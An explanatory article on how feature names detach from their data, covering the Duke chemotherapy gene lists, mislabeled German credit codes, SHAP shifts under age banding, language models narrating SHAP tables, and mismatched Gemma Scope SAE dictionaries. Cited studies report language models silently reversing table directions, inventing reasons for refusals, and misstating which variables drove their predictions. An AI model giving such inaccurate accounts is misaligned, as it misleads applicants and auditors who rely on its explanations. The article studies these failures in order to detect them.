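In 2006 Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke reported that they could predict which patients would respond to seven chemotherapy drugs. They used microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once and store each measurement in a row with an identifier such as 1881_at. For each drug, they chose the laboratory-grown cancer cells most sensitive and most resistant to it, found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and trained a model on those genes. They also published the gene lists, which readers could use to interpret the biology behind the predictions.

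Statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas tried to reproduce the method because their colleagues wanted to use it. Coombes, Wang and Baggerly (2007), in *Microarrays*, reported that the published gene lists were off by one row, with 1881_at, for example, in place of 1882_at. After shifting the lists by one row, they could match them exactly for three of the seven drugs. The lists for the other four drugs still contained genes that Duke's own software did not select.

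The Duke researchers replied in the same issue. They blamed a software problem for the shift, posted new lists, and argued that the mistake did not affect their main results because the training data, not the gene lists, define the models. They were right on that narrow point, for the same reason that swapping two headings leaves a credit score unchanged. But doctors could not judge a model with dozens of genes from its arithmetic, and seeing familiar genes on the list gave them a reason to trust it.

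The same shift appeared in the group's next set of predictions. A 2007 paper by Hsu and colleagues gave 45 identifiers for the drug cisplatin and drew attention to ERCC1 and ERCC4, genes that help cells repair DNA. Researchers already knew that DNA repair can make cancer cells resistant to cisplatin, so the list seemed to make biological sense. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, worked out where it had come from:

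1. They plotted the activity of the listed genes in the 30 kinds of cancer cell from which the data came. The sensitive and resistant cells did not separate.
2. They replaced each gene with the one in the next row of the table, for example row 98 for row 97. The cells now fell into two clear groups.
3. Hsu and colleagues had used only some of the 30 kinds of cell, so Baggerly and Coombes guessed which ones from the groups, ran Duke's software on them, and counted how many of the shifted genes it selected. The first guess gave 30. They then tried every change to a single kind of cell, kept the best, and repeated this until the count stopped rising, at 41.
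4. With those cells, the software reproduced the published figure exactly.

Of the 45 identifiers, 41 were one row off. The other four, two for ERCC1 and one each for ERCC4 and FANCM, were for the DNA repair genes that Hsu and colleagues had singled out. The software had not selected any of these four. Two of them were not on the type of microarray that supplied the data, so there were no measurements for them. Baggerly and Coombes could not tell how these genes got onto the list, but ERCC1 or ERCC4 had also appeared without explanation in the original lists for three other drugs.

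A program could have checked in a second whether each identifier exists in the source table. This would have caught the two missing identifiers, which should have been enough to make someone look further. It would not have caught the 41 shifted ones, since each is a real row in the same table. Step 1 catches both kinds because it involves looking up the named gene in the data and checking whether it behaves as described in the explanation.

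Expert judgement did not help much here, because hardly anyone knows how 45 genes should behave together. In teaching slides hosted by the Gulf Coast Consortia (2025), Baggerly still uses the Duke lists as an example and warns that our intuition about what makes sense is very poor with so many variables.

### What happened at Duke afterwards

Duke used the predictions to choose treatments in three clinical trials. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) reports that 56 patients with breast cancer and 71 with lung cancer had enrolled by July 2010. Duke suspended the breast cancer trial in October 2009, restarted it in February 2010, suspended it again in July and ended it in November. By February 2011 it had also ended the other two trials, and the researchers had retracted the 2006 paper and the cisplatin paper.

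The row shift was only part of the problem. When Baggerly and Coombes repeated the whole procedure without the mistakes, its predictions were no better than chance. According to the NIH notice *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015), the US Office of Research Integrity also concluded that Potti had committed misconduct by altering data, in one manuscript by reversing the recorded response of 24 of 133 patients. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings. The notice doesn't mention the row shift, and in 2007 the statisticians said they did not believe any of the errors they found were intentional.

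The gene lists are therefore good evidence of how a shifted name can support a false explanation, but we can learn little from them about how much harm such a shift does by itself.

### Values that change under a fixed heading

In the Duke case, the names moved and the measurements stayed in place, but the reverse also happens. Baggerly and Coombes recall a 2002 microarray competition in which someone had deleted one cell in an Excel sheet and moved the rest of that column up, which gave roughly a third of the data the wrong annotations. In another study, most of the sample names were three places away from their measurements, probably because three files were missing.

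Software that matches columns by position can attach names to the wrong columns. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* page offers the original file and an all-numeric version from Strathclyde University with several extra columns. If an analyst applies the original file's column names in order to the numeric version, the names will be wrong from the first extra column onwards.

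The help page for gamclass shows how hard such an error can be to rule out. It lists "good" and "bad" as the possible values of column 18 and describes column 21 as numeric. In the original order, column 18 is the number of the borrower's dependents, and the outcome is column 21, after the 20 inputs. The package may have rearranged the columns, or either the help page or the table may have the outcome's labels in the wrong place. Counting the values in these columns would probably settle the question, because the true outcome splits 700 to 300.

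Sometimes a column heading stays the same while people change what it means. Baggerly and Coombes compared 12 sources from 2006 to 2009 that showed which cells the Duke group had classified as "sensitive" or "resistant" to ten drugs. For every drug with more than one source, the two labels switched at least once. Which group is labeled sensitive determines whether a doctor should offer the drug or withhold it. The labels are easy to swap when software stores the groups as 0 and 1, because the numbers don't show which group is which.

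Counting the codes can expose such a change, but it may not identify the cause. The 2006 paper reported 23 patients sensitive to the drug doxorubicin and 99 resistant to it, while the study it named as its source had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. Both pairs add to 122, so the statisticians first suspected a simple reversal. But in the file that Duke later posted, only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant.

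Coding standards also differ between datasets. In COMPAS, "Hispanic" is a race, whereas in the US census it is an ethnicity that people of any race can have. An analyst who combined the two datasets because both have a "race" column would mix two classifications. The COMPAS column for recidivism, or reoffending, records whether police arrested the person again. Fabris and colleagues warn that rearrest depends on where and how the police work as well as on who commits crimes. The data therefore do not support an explanation such as "this raises the risk of reoffending", which takes its meaning from the column's heading.

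Units need a separate check. In the Adult dataset, capital gains are in dollars, but the census bureau capped them at $99,999 to protect people's identities, so that value means "this much or more". The German credit amounts are in Deutsche Marks of the 1970s. In Elstner and Potthast's example letter, the applicant started a job in December 2024 and earns 2,290 Deutsche Marks, more than two decades after Germany adopted the euro. The language model copied the unit correctly but left out the original date, which readers need to judge what the amount was worth.

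### What comparing the headings can catch

The obvious safeguard is to save the ordered list of column names when training a model and to reject any later file whose list differs. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it compares only the names, not the data under them. The lender's examples below are invented.

| What went wrong | Do the headings still match? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
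| The lender's new file has debt before income, headings included | No | Comparing the headings |
| The lender's income column changes from monthly to yearly | Yes | A median about 12 times as high |
| Someone deletes a cell and moves the column up | Yes | An empty cell at the bottom, or rows that disagree with the original file |
| "Yes" and "no" trade places for foreign workers | Yes | Counting the codes |
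| One code covers single men and married women | Yes | The bank's own description of its codes |
| Names were already on the wrong columns when the model was trained | Yes | Testing whether a named column behaves as expected |

The last row is the most troublesome. If a name is already wrong when the list is saved at training time, later files are checked against the wrong name, and any file that repeats the mistake will pass.

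Keeping names attached to their data is easier than finding out later that they have separated. Baggerly and Coombes traced many of these errors to a few habits: storing 0 and 1 instead of words, sorting one column of a set, and keeping data and annotations in separate tables with no shared identifier. Their group now writes most of its reports as documents that rerun the whole analysis, and it uses R's row and column labels, which stay attached to the values as the software transforms them. They say this has made their work much more reproducible. These practices would not have helped with the German credit data, where the labels were already wrong when they reached the analyst.

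### When the name is right but the influence changes

An explanation can also change greatly while every name in it stays correct. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how much SHAP values depend on the way a table stores a variable, such as age in years or in bands.

They illustrate the problem with four loan applicants aged 30, 40, 50 and 40. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that a linear model adds 0.1 to the score for each year of age. The average age is 40, so the SHAP value of age for Ann, who is 30, is

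0.1 × (30 − 40) = −1.0

Now the lender groups the ages into "under 50" and "50 and over" and represents each band by its median. Ann counts as 40, the average of the four becomes 42.5, and the SHAP value is

0.1 × (40 − 42.5) = −0.25

The first number measures the effect of being 30, while the second measures the effect of being under 50, which is true of three of the four applicants. The model is the same in both cases, and "age" still refers to age.

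Hwang and colleagues found large effects in real data. They used records of 46,144 people in Virginia to predict who earned more than $50,000, and retrained the model each time they changed the bands. Age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking of influences. For people whose most important variable had been age, it frequently fell by three to five places. (The ranking is long because each category of a variable such as occupation gets its own column.)

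They then kept the model fixed and changed only the data that SHAP received, as a lender might do to hide its use of age from an auditor. For one person, dividing age into 12 bands moved it from first to fifth in importance. They also had a program search for the band edges that made age look least important. Even so, for at least 88% of people the influences still added up to the model's original decision. On a second dataset, about public health insurance, combining White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race almost to zero, and about 98% of the explanations still agreed with the original decisions.

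An auditor can tell a change in age bands from a naming error by comparing the influences without their names. Swapping two headings leaves the numbers the same, like the +1.6 and −0.5 in the lender's first example, while changing the bands produces different numbers. Someone can fix a naming error by looking up or reconstructing the correct name. But there is no single correct way to divide ages into bands, so the explanation should include the bands used, and an auditor should ask to see the result with the original ages too.

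The two problems can occur together. If an analyst merges two categories and keeps the name of only one, the influence changes and the name becomes wrong. The "female" code in German credit has this fault because its label describes only one of the two categories it combines.

### Five checks, in order

The cheapest checks come first. A table that passes one of them can still fail the next.

1. **Names.** Confirm that every name in the explanation exists in the table that trained the model, and that the documentation describes that version of the table.
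2. **Order.** Connect names to values through a shared identifier and never by position. Then trace a few complete rows back to the original file, including one near the end, where the effects of a deleted cell or missing file will still be visible.
3. **Units.** Compare the median and range of each numeric column with the training data and the documented unit. Look for large numbers of identical values at the top of the range, which suggest a cap.
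4. **Code counts.** Count each code and compare the totals with a published description of the same people. Totals can't reveal a merged category, and they can miss a reversal if the two groups are about the same size.
5. **Known relationships.** Choose a few names from the explanation, go back to the columns or rows they refer to, and recompute something whose answer is already known, such as whether a gene really differs between sensitive and resistant cells. This takes the most work, but it can expose names that have been wrong since before training.

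## Checking explanations written by a language model that reads the names

A conventional credit model never processes the word "income", but a language model does, and its training text included many statements about income. Some people give a language model the rows of a table and ask it for a prediction. Others use a conventional model for the prediction, compute SHAP values, and have a language model turn them into prose for the applicant. When the language model reads the feature name, the associations it learned in training can change the prediction in the first case and the explanation in the second.

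### What a name is worth to a model that predicts

Ma and colleagues, whose tasks with swapped names came up earlier, measured how much names help in terms of R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a true value, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values. Always guessing the average scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0. If the true values are 10, 20 and 30, the predictions 12, 20 and 28 score 1 − 8/200 = 0.96. Predicting 30, 20 and 10 scores 1 − 800/200 = −3.

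The five models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B. With five solved rows and no names, their median R² across the 20 datasets was 0.003, about as good as guessing the average. With correct names it was 0.346. The researchers then broke the match between names and columns in several ways:

| Names in the prompt | Gain in R² over no names |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.343 |
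| Correct, but with every column multiplied by an undisclosed factor | 0.234 |
| Shuffled onto the wrong columns | 0.046 |
| Taken from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

Almost none of the 0.046 came from the shuffled names. Those prompts still correctly named the quantity to predict, and in a paired comparison the shuffled names added only about 0.01 to the effect of that correct name. The −0.063 is not distinguishable from zero in a similar comparison. On average, a misplaced name was about as useful as no name. It can be worse than no name when the model has no solved rows to learn from, as in Pattabhi's test on the heart disease data, where two of three small models did better without the chest-pain variable than with its wrong labels.

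Averages over real datasets can't show whether a model is following the names or the numbers, because the two normally agree. The 25 tasks built from textbook formulas can, because only the names distinguish the two inputs. In the beam task, the bending is proportional to 1/(width × depth³). The model predicts the bending for a width of 100 and a depth of 200, then again with the two values swapped. By the formula, the first beam bends a quarter as much as the second. A model scores +1 if it predicts this ratio, −1 if it predicts the opposite (four times as much), and 0 if it treats the two inputs alike.

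The numbers were the same in all three conditions, but the median score was positive in all 25 tasks with the correct names, negative in all 25 with the names exchanged, and about 0 with neutral descriptions.

In 12 of the tasks, Ma and colleagues then replaced some or all of the five examples with ones that contradicted the names. This is close to a real naming error, where every row of data conflicts with the heading. When all five examples contradicted the names, the median score fell from 0.89 to −0.24. Without names, the same examples lowered it from 0 to −0.86. The wrong names therefore cancelled out much of the evidence, and five contradicting examples with names had about the same effect as 2.4 without them. In a task about soil strength, the median prediction followed the names completely even when all five examples contradicted them.

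Ma and colleagues estimated that the names, rather than the examples, accounted for 0.81 of a prediction by Gemini 3 Flash and 0.04 of one by DeepSeek-V3.2. When the examples were not enough to tell which input was which, Gemini made the smallest errors and DeepSeek the largest. A model that makes good use of correct names may therefore keep relying on a wrong one for longer. More examples reduce this problem. With 20, the names lost most of their influence as more of the examples contradicted them.

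### Do names explain why models misdescribe themselves?

If a language model makes the prediction, a user can also ask it which variables mattered. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) compared such answers with SHAP values. They had four small open models predict company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences, without giving them solved examples. For each numeric variable, they checked whether higher values went with higher SHAP values, lower ones or neither. Separately, they asked the model whether the variable's impact would be positive, negative or neutral.

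The two matched for an average of 25% to 57% of the variables, depending on the model and the prompt, while guessing would give 33%. AlMarri and colleagues suggest that names cause the mismatches, because a word like "cash" or "profit" suggests a direction to the model regardless of the data.

The experiment doesn't establish that names cause the disagreement between the stated reasons and the SHAP values. The prompt for the stated reasons contained only the task and the variable's name, with no data, so the answers were almost certainly based on those. But the prompt for the predictions contained the names too. If the names had influenced both in the same way, the answers would have agreed with the SHAP values. The researchers would have had to repeat the comparison with neutral names to test whether names were the cause, and they didn't.

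Other causes are plausible. The models were weak predictors, with an average AUC between 0.53 and 0.64, and two of them did worse than guessing on the licence data. The SHAP values were estimates from only four random orders of the variables. The question was also ambiguous, since a model asked about a variable's impact "on the classification task" might answer "positive" because the variable is useful. Disagreement also occurs where there are no variable names. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026), a study of automated ratings of teaching, found consistently low agreement between SHAP and language models about which sentences mattered.

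A model's explanation can also be judged by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, rather than by its agreement with SHAP. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses this standard and concludes that such explanations do help.

AlMarri and colleagues propose replacing the names in the prompt with neutral ones such as f₁ and f₂, then restoring them for the reader. This could worsen the predictions of a model that works without solved examples. In Ma and colleagues' study, removing all the names in that situation lowered the median R² from −0.3 to −13.4. Neutral names make more sense when the model only has to describe numbers that another program has computed. Even then, restoring the names relies on the same documentation, so a naming error would return with them.

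### Turning a SHAP table into prose

When a language model only writes up the results, we can compare its account with a fixed table. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) used this comparison in *How good is my story?* to test what models do with a table that makes no sense. They took 60 predictions from three datasets, about football awards, credit and school results, and gave four models the four largest SHAP values for each prediction. In one version, they reversed every sign and the order of importance, so that a table might show that scoring goals hurt a team's chance of an award. A second model then recorded the direction each account gave for each variable.

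With unaltered tables, the accounts gave the right direction at least 96% of the time. With reversed tables, the researchers expected models that followed their instructions to give the original direction about 4% of the time, through ordinary mistakes. The actual figure was between 15% and 31%, depending on the model, apparently because the models had changed some of the signs back.

The direction of these changes is weak evidence that the models chose the more plausible sign, because undoing a reversal always restores the original sign, which is usually the sensible one. Which signs they changed is more informative. In the school data, the models most often changed the sign for the number of classes a student had failed, which is hard to present as an advantage.

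That experiment used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested newer models on real, unaltered tables. They selected 100 people from each of four datasets who had received an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan, and had five models explain the three largest SHAP values to each person.

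| Model | Correct directions, all four datasets | Correct directions, German credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 60.5% |

The problem had nearly disappeared in the best model but was still common in the small ones, which a bank might prefer because they are cheap or can run on its own computers. In 86% of the cases where an account got the direction wrong, it presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal.

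Van den Bulck and colleagues found two causes, one of which was an expectation about the variable. In a dataset of Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in the person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed the direction of this effect in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience "correlates with stability and commitment". More women than men were in that group, so 63% of women and 30% of men received an explanation that gave the wrong direction for the most important variable.

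The other cause was the decision itself. For a third of the students, all three variables pointed towards passing, so the models had no reason to give for the bad outcome. Two of them made one up, telling students who had never failed a class that "you've faced challenges in the past".

### Invented reasons and replaced directions

If a naming error puts a surprising direction into the table, a language model can follow the table and invent a reason for the direction, much as Dave and colleagues did for their heart patient when they called asymptomatic chest pain the most severe type. Or it can replace the direction with the expected one without mentioning the change.

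An invented reason misleads readers, but they can still see the odd claim and question it. Replacing the direction removes that claim, leaving an explanation that reads well, agrees with common sense, and gives readers no reason to check the name.

This has probably happened with the German credit dataset. Van den Bulck and colleagues report that 43% of the wrong directions there came from three values that sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour: having no checking account, having no or unknown savings, and having a "critical" credit history. GPT-4o mini never gave the right direction for these values, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 gave it 80% to 94% of the time. The study treats these errors as cases where a model's expectations overrode a correct table.

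But the study cites the 1994 version of the data, the one with the faulty documentation. *SAFES* (2024) reprints the old list of codes, and Fabris and colleagues give the corrected one. Matching them by number suggests that all three labels are wrong:

| Variable and code | Old label | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| Checking account, 4 | No checking account | 200 Deutsche Marks or more |
| Savings, 5 | Unknown or no savings | 1,000 Deutsche Marks or more |
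| Credit history, 4 | Critical account | Something else, since "critical account" is code 1 |

Van den Bulck and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but the repayment figures fit it. Le Quy and colleagues found that 88.3% of the people labelled as having no checking account were good risks, compared with about half of those labelled as overdrawn. Such a high rate would be strange if these people had no account, but not if they had money in one.

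If so, GPT-4o mini was right that having no savings should not help an applicant, but its accounts were still worse than the others. For an applicant with at least 1,000 marks in savings, a faithful account says that having no savings helped, which gets the direction right but the name wrong. GPT-4o mini's version says that having no savings hurt, which gets both wrong and removes the statement that might have exposed the error in the old labels.

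A high score for faithfulness is no protection against the wrong name. The study prints part of an account in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 tells an applicant that their checking account holds between 0 and 200 marks. That matches the old label for code 2. According to the corrected list, the account was overdrawn. (The study also compares men with women in this dataset, using the variable that cannot separate them, so those comparisons are unreliable too.)

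The same limit applies to automatic correction. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, built a system in which one model writes the account, a second extracts its claims, and a simple rule compares them with the SHAP table so that the writer can revise whatever doesn't match. The best version reduced the number of unfaithful accounts by 90% in three rounds. This method works well for correcting replaced directions, but if a variable is misnamed, it would also make the writer report that variable's influence more faithfully under the wrong name. The first drafts are worth keeping, because a variable whose direction the writer repeatedly gets wrong may be misnamed.

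Software is unlikely to catch the invented reasons, because the models are good at making a bad reason sound normal. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. When they rewrote 47 reasons by hand to make them less sensible, perplexity rose for 42. But the reasons that models gave for the reversed tables did not have consistently higher perplexity than ordinary ones, and for two of the four models it was lower.

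### A test with three sets of names

A practitioner can find out which of these things a writing model does by changing only the names:

1. Fix the attribution table. Describe each person's values as "above average" or "below average", because a figure like 2,400 would reveal that a column headed "missed payments" holds something else.
2. Have the model write the account three times: with the documented names, with neutral ones such as "variable 1", and with two names exchanged. Choose two that suggest opposite directions, and move their descriptions with them.
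3. Have a different model read each account, without the table, and record whether each variable raised or lowered the chance of approval. Avoid "positive" and "negative", which are ambiguous. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 such readings by hand and found 94 entirely correct.
4. Compare the recorded directions with the signs in the table.

Suppose the lender's table has a column headed "missed payments" that really counts payments made on time. For one applicant, all three values are above average, and the SHAP values are +0.9, +0.6 and −0.4. The invented results are:

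| Influence in the table | Documented names | Neutral names | First two names exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | Income: raised | Variable 1: raised | Missed payments: **lowered** |
| +0.6 | Missed payments: **lowered** | Variable 2: raised | Income: raised |
| −0.4 | Debt: lowered | Variable 3: lowered | Debt: lowered |

The two entries in bold contradict the table. With neutral names the model makes no mistakes, so it can read the signs. When the name "missed payments" moves to the other column, the mistake moves with it, so the model is replacing the direction because of the name. The applicant, who pays on time, would read that missed payments had counted against them. If the model had followed the table, it would have written that missed payments helped, and a loan officer would probably have asked why.

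Mistakes that remain with neutral names can't come from expectations about the variables. If these mistakes mostly present variables that helped the applicant as reasons for a refusal, the cause is probably a tendency to justify the decision. If the directions are right with the documented names and wrong only after the names are exchanged, the current explanations may be fine, but the model's explanations would hide a naming error if one occurred. Because the exchange in effect plants such an error, it is worth running even when everyone trusts the documentation.

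Checking the explanation for one applicant is not enough, because models also make ordinary mistakes. A sample of 50 or 100 applicants should include some cases where a variable has a surprising direction and some refusals where every important variable was favourable, because these cases caused most of the problems in the 2026 study.

If the language model also makes the prediction, the table can change with the names, so the SHAP values must be recomputed for each set of names. AlMarri and colleagues needed about 440 model calls per person for 21 variables, so three sets of names would take about 1,320. A version of the test that needs fewer model calls follows the beam task by exchanging two values, measuring how the prediction changes, and repeating this with the names exchanged. The test is harder to apply to the labels that language models write for features inside a network, because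 there is no table of known signs to compare them with.

A model can pass this test even if the documented names are wrong. If the column headed "income" holds savings, both names suggest the same direction, and a perfectly faithful model will describe the wrong variable in every explanation. Only the earlier checks, which compare the name with the original records and the column's behaviour, can catch this error.

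## Matching a feature dictionary to its model, layer and labels

A label such as "French wine" belongs to one numbered feature of one SAE, which learned from the activations of one model at one hook point. Before anyone can test whether the label is true, they have to make sure that it sits on the feature that the labelling model described. Six things must agree:

- the model, including whether it is a base model, which has only learned to continue text, or a chat model made from it by further training
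- the hook point
- the SAE file
- the feature's index, meaning its number within the SAE
- the activation convention, meaning the formula and scaling that give a feature its strength
- the label file

If the model, layer or label file doesn't match the feature dictionary, the software will often run anyway. Each feature index still corresponds to a line in the label file, and the dashboard still shows readable text.

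### What a dictionary page lists

In 2024 Google published Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and Neuronpedia hosts the dictionaries. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b · 7-gemmascope-res-131k* is a typical page:

| What has to agree | What the page lists |
|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2-9B (the "pt" in the file path means "pretrained", so this is the base model) |
| Hook point | blocks.7.hook_resid_post |
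| SAE file | google/gemma-scope-9b-pt-res/layer_7/width_131k/average_l0_119 |
| Feature index | 131,072 features, which the reader looks up by number |
| Activation convention | Architecture "jumprelu", activation function "relu" |
| Label file | Nothing among the settings |

The last part of the file path gives the average L0, which is the average number of features active per token. The labels are on the individual feature pages, and users can download all of them in a separate file.

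The two entries for the activation convention conflict. ReLU keeps every positive number, while JumpReLU keeps only numbers above a threshold the SAE learned for that feature. With a threshold of 2 and an input of 1.5, ReLU gives 1.5 and JumpReLU gives 0. If someone rebuilt this SAE with plain ReLU, some features would be active that are inactive in the original. The "relu" is probably a leftover default, since older versions of SAELens, a widely used library for training and loading SAEs, filled it in automatically. Other such mismatches are deliberate. According to SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the library saves BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs, so the name changes between training and use.

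Scaling is also part of the convention. SAELens can rescale activations before training so that their average length is the square root of the number of entries. For Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 entries, that is 48. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives a length of 149 for the activations at layer 12. These would be about three times too large for an SAE trained on activations rescaled to 48.

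A layer number alone does not identify a hook point. The GPT-2 dictionary with feature 4691 reads the stream as it enters block 7, and the Gemma dictionary above reads it as it leaves block 7. Both hook points could reasonably be called "layer 7", though they are one block apart.

The text used to label features can also differ from the text used to train the SAE. For one dictionary, Neuronpedia lists training passages of 1,024 tokens, but the examples on its feature pages come from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each. A feature that activates only late in a long document would have no good examples among these prompts, so its label would have to be based on something else.

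### The SAE that seemed to have 2,304 features

In issue 549 on SAELens's public issue tracker, *Canonical SAEs missing matching explanations (Gemma-2-2B)*, a user mistook a correct label file for the wrong one. The user, SleepyLan, wanted labels for an SAE from layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B. They checked the second dimension of the SAE's decoder matrix (`W_dec.shape[1]`), which was 2,304, and mistook it for the number of features. Neuronpedia's label file had about 16,384 rows, so many of its indices seemed to be out of range. SleepyLan asked for a smaller label file or instructions for cropping the large one.

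But 2,304 is the width of the model's activations, the length of the list of numbers at each token. The documentation of SAELens gives exactly this figure for Gemma 2 2B. The library's own program settles which dimension is which, because SAELens creates the decoder with one row per feature and one column per entry of the activation. For this SAE the shapes should be:

| Array | Shape | Where the features are |
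|---|---|---|
| `W_dec` (decoder) | 16,384 × 2,304 | One per row |
| `W_enc` (encoder) | 2,304 × 16,384 | One per column |
| `b_enc` (encoder constants) | 16,384 | One per entry |

`W_dec.shape[0]` should equal the number of features on the dictionary's page, and `W_dec.shape[1]` should equal the model's width. The length of `b_enc` is the safest feature count because `b_enc` has only one dimension. For labels, it is better to compare the highest index than the number of rows, because some features, such as 4691, have two labels and others may have none. If counting starts at 0, the highest possible index here is 16,383.

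The mistake is easy to make because papers usually describe each feature as a column of the decoder matrix, while SAELens stores each feature as a row. The word "canonical" in the release name may also have suggested a selected subset. Cropping the label file to 2,304 rows would have stopped the error messages but discarded 14,080 labels (86%).

Checking the width also helps distinguish gemma-2b, a model from the first Gemma generation, from its successor, gemma-2-2b. Neuronpedia has dictionaries for both. The dictionary with the 128-token prompts belongs to gemma-2b. Like SleepyLan's, it covers the residual stream after block 10 and has 16,384 features, so a user who confused the two dictionaries could attach every label without getting an error message. But the width is 2,048 for gemma-2b and 2,304 for gemma-2-2b.

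### Several SAEs with the same shape

A label file can match an SAE's shape and still belong to a different SAE. Google's online folder for Gemma 2 2B, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, contained five SAEs with about 16,000 features for layer 10, with average L0 values of 21, 39, 77, 166 and 395. All five have the same model, hook point and shape. The label file that SleepyLan found is named "10-gemmascope-res-16k", which fits any of them. Someone who applied the labels of one to the features of another would get wrong labels for every feature and no warning. Only the full file path distinguishes the five, and in April 2025 the Neuronpedia page for layer 12 did not list it. A reader could only try to identify that page's SAE by comparing its measured L0, 80.47, with the folder names.

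The folder also contained an entry called "canonical" beside the five, presumably a second copy of whichever SAE Google recommended. At layer 2, Google had folders for average L0s of 141 and 142, uploaded about a month apart. These could be one SAE whose L0 Google measured twice, though the names alone don't prove it. Google knew of the general problem. In 2024, *Update README.md* by ArthurConmyGDM added a warning to a Gemma Scope page that "we have small labelling issues, and some SAEs appear twice in this repo". "Labelling" here means the naming of SAEs and their folders, not the text that describes features.

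By November 2024, Google had removed much of the duplication. For 24 of the model's 26 layers, the latest change was the deletion of a "canonical" folder. SAELens still uses the word "canonical" in the ID that users type to load the recommended SAE. This is convenient, but the ID is an alias for another name, so it does not show which of the five files the user has. It is less clear whether the "small labelling issues" were fixed, because the warning did not list them.

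In the successor, Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues sort the SAEs into folders by hook point and replace the measured average number of active features in each name with a category, as in "layer_12_width_16k_l0_small". A new measurement can therefore no longer produce a second name for the same SAE. "Small" means a target of 10 to 20 active features, "medium" 30 to 60 and "large" 60 to 150. A settings file beside each SAE gives the exact figure.

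A new mistake appeared under the new scheme. The page for the SAEs of the 4-billion-parameter chat model names the model correctly at the top, then describes one of its folders as holding SAEs for "gemma-v3-270m-pt", a base model about a fifteenth of the size. Someone probably copied the sentence from the smaller model's page. The example program on the page seems to have been copied too, since it tries to load layer 12. The folder covers only four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, which are roughly layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 of the 4B model's 34. Layer 12 fits the 270M model, which has 18 layers. A user who runs the example will probably get an error, but a user who only reads the page gets no warning that the model name is wrong.

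New dictionaries can also go without labels for a while. An issue of Neuronpedia's newsletter announced that the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs were final while the site was still uploading pages and automated labels. During such a gap, a missing label means only that nobody has uploaded it yet.

### A base-model SAE on a chat model

In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, the user ShayanShamsi loaded the right SAE file but gave it activations from a different version of the model. The SAE came from layer 20 of the base model Gemma 2 9B, and its folder name listed an average L0 of 68. ShayanShamsi applied it to the chat version and counted the active features at each of 83 tokens. The first token had 5,245. The other 82 had between 56 and 155, with an average of about 105, and 76 of them had more than 68. The count included only activations greater than 1, so the true numbers may have been higher.

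Google replied that this was expected. Chat models generally have larger activations, so more features get past their thresholds. Suppose three features each have a threshold of 4. If the base model gives them inputs of 2, 3 and 5, one is active. If the chat model's activations are 1.4 times as large, the inputs become 2.8, 4.2 and 7, and two are active.

This explanation is plausible, but the user did not run the same text through the base model, so some of the difference could come from the text. The 5,245 probably has a separate cause, since language models tend to produce enormous activations at the first token. Researchers often leave that position out when they train and measure SAEs. Including it would raise the average from 105 to 167.

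The labels may still be useful. Google's reply linked to earlier work which found that SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models, so a feature for French wine may well remain one. But anything that depends on how strongly or how often a feature is active no longer holds. A dashboard that lists every active feature would show about 50% more labels per token than the folder name indicates, many of them for features that barely passed their threshold. An alarm triggered above a certain activation strength would go off more often, even if the chat model had learned nothing new about the subject.

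Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that every SAE for a Gemma 3 base model has a version finetuned for the chat model. Because the chat version starts from the base version's features, the same index probably refers to something similar in both at first. But finetuning can change a feature, so each dictionary needs its own labels, or at least a comparison with the other.

### When "activation" means more than one thing

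The model, file and index can all be right and the numbers still differ because two programs calculate activations differently. OpenAI found this in its own neuron explanations. GPT-2 turns each neuron's input x into an activation with a function called GELU:

GELU(x) = x × Φ(x)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below x. In August 2023, OpenAI added a correction to the README (the introductory page) of its automated-interpretability software. It had run the GPT-2 models with an optimised version of GELU instead of the original one, so the activations behind its explanations were slightly off. The README gives the differences for GPT-2 Small:

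| Percentile of all differences | Difference in activation |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.0090 |
| 90th | 0.0252 |
| 99th | 0.0839 |
| 99.9th | 0.1736 |

If the optimised version was the common approximation x / (1 + e^(−1.702x)), it differs from GELU by at most about 0.02 for any input. The larger differences would then have built up from one layer to the next.

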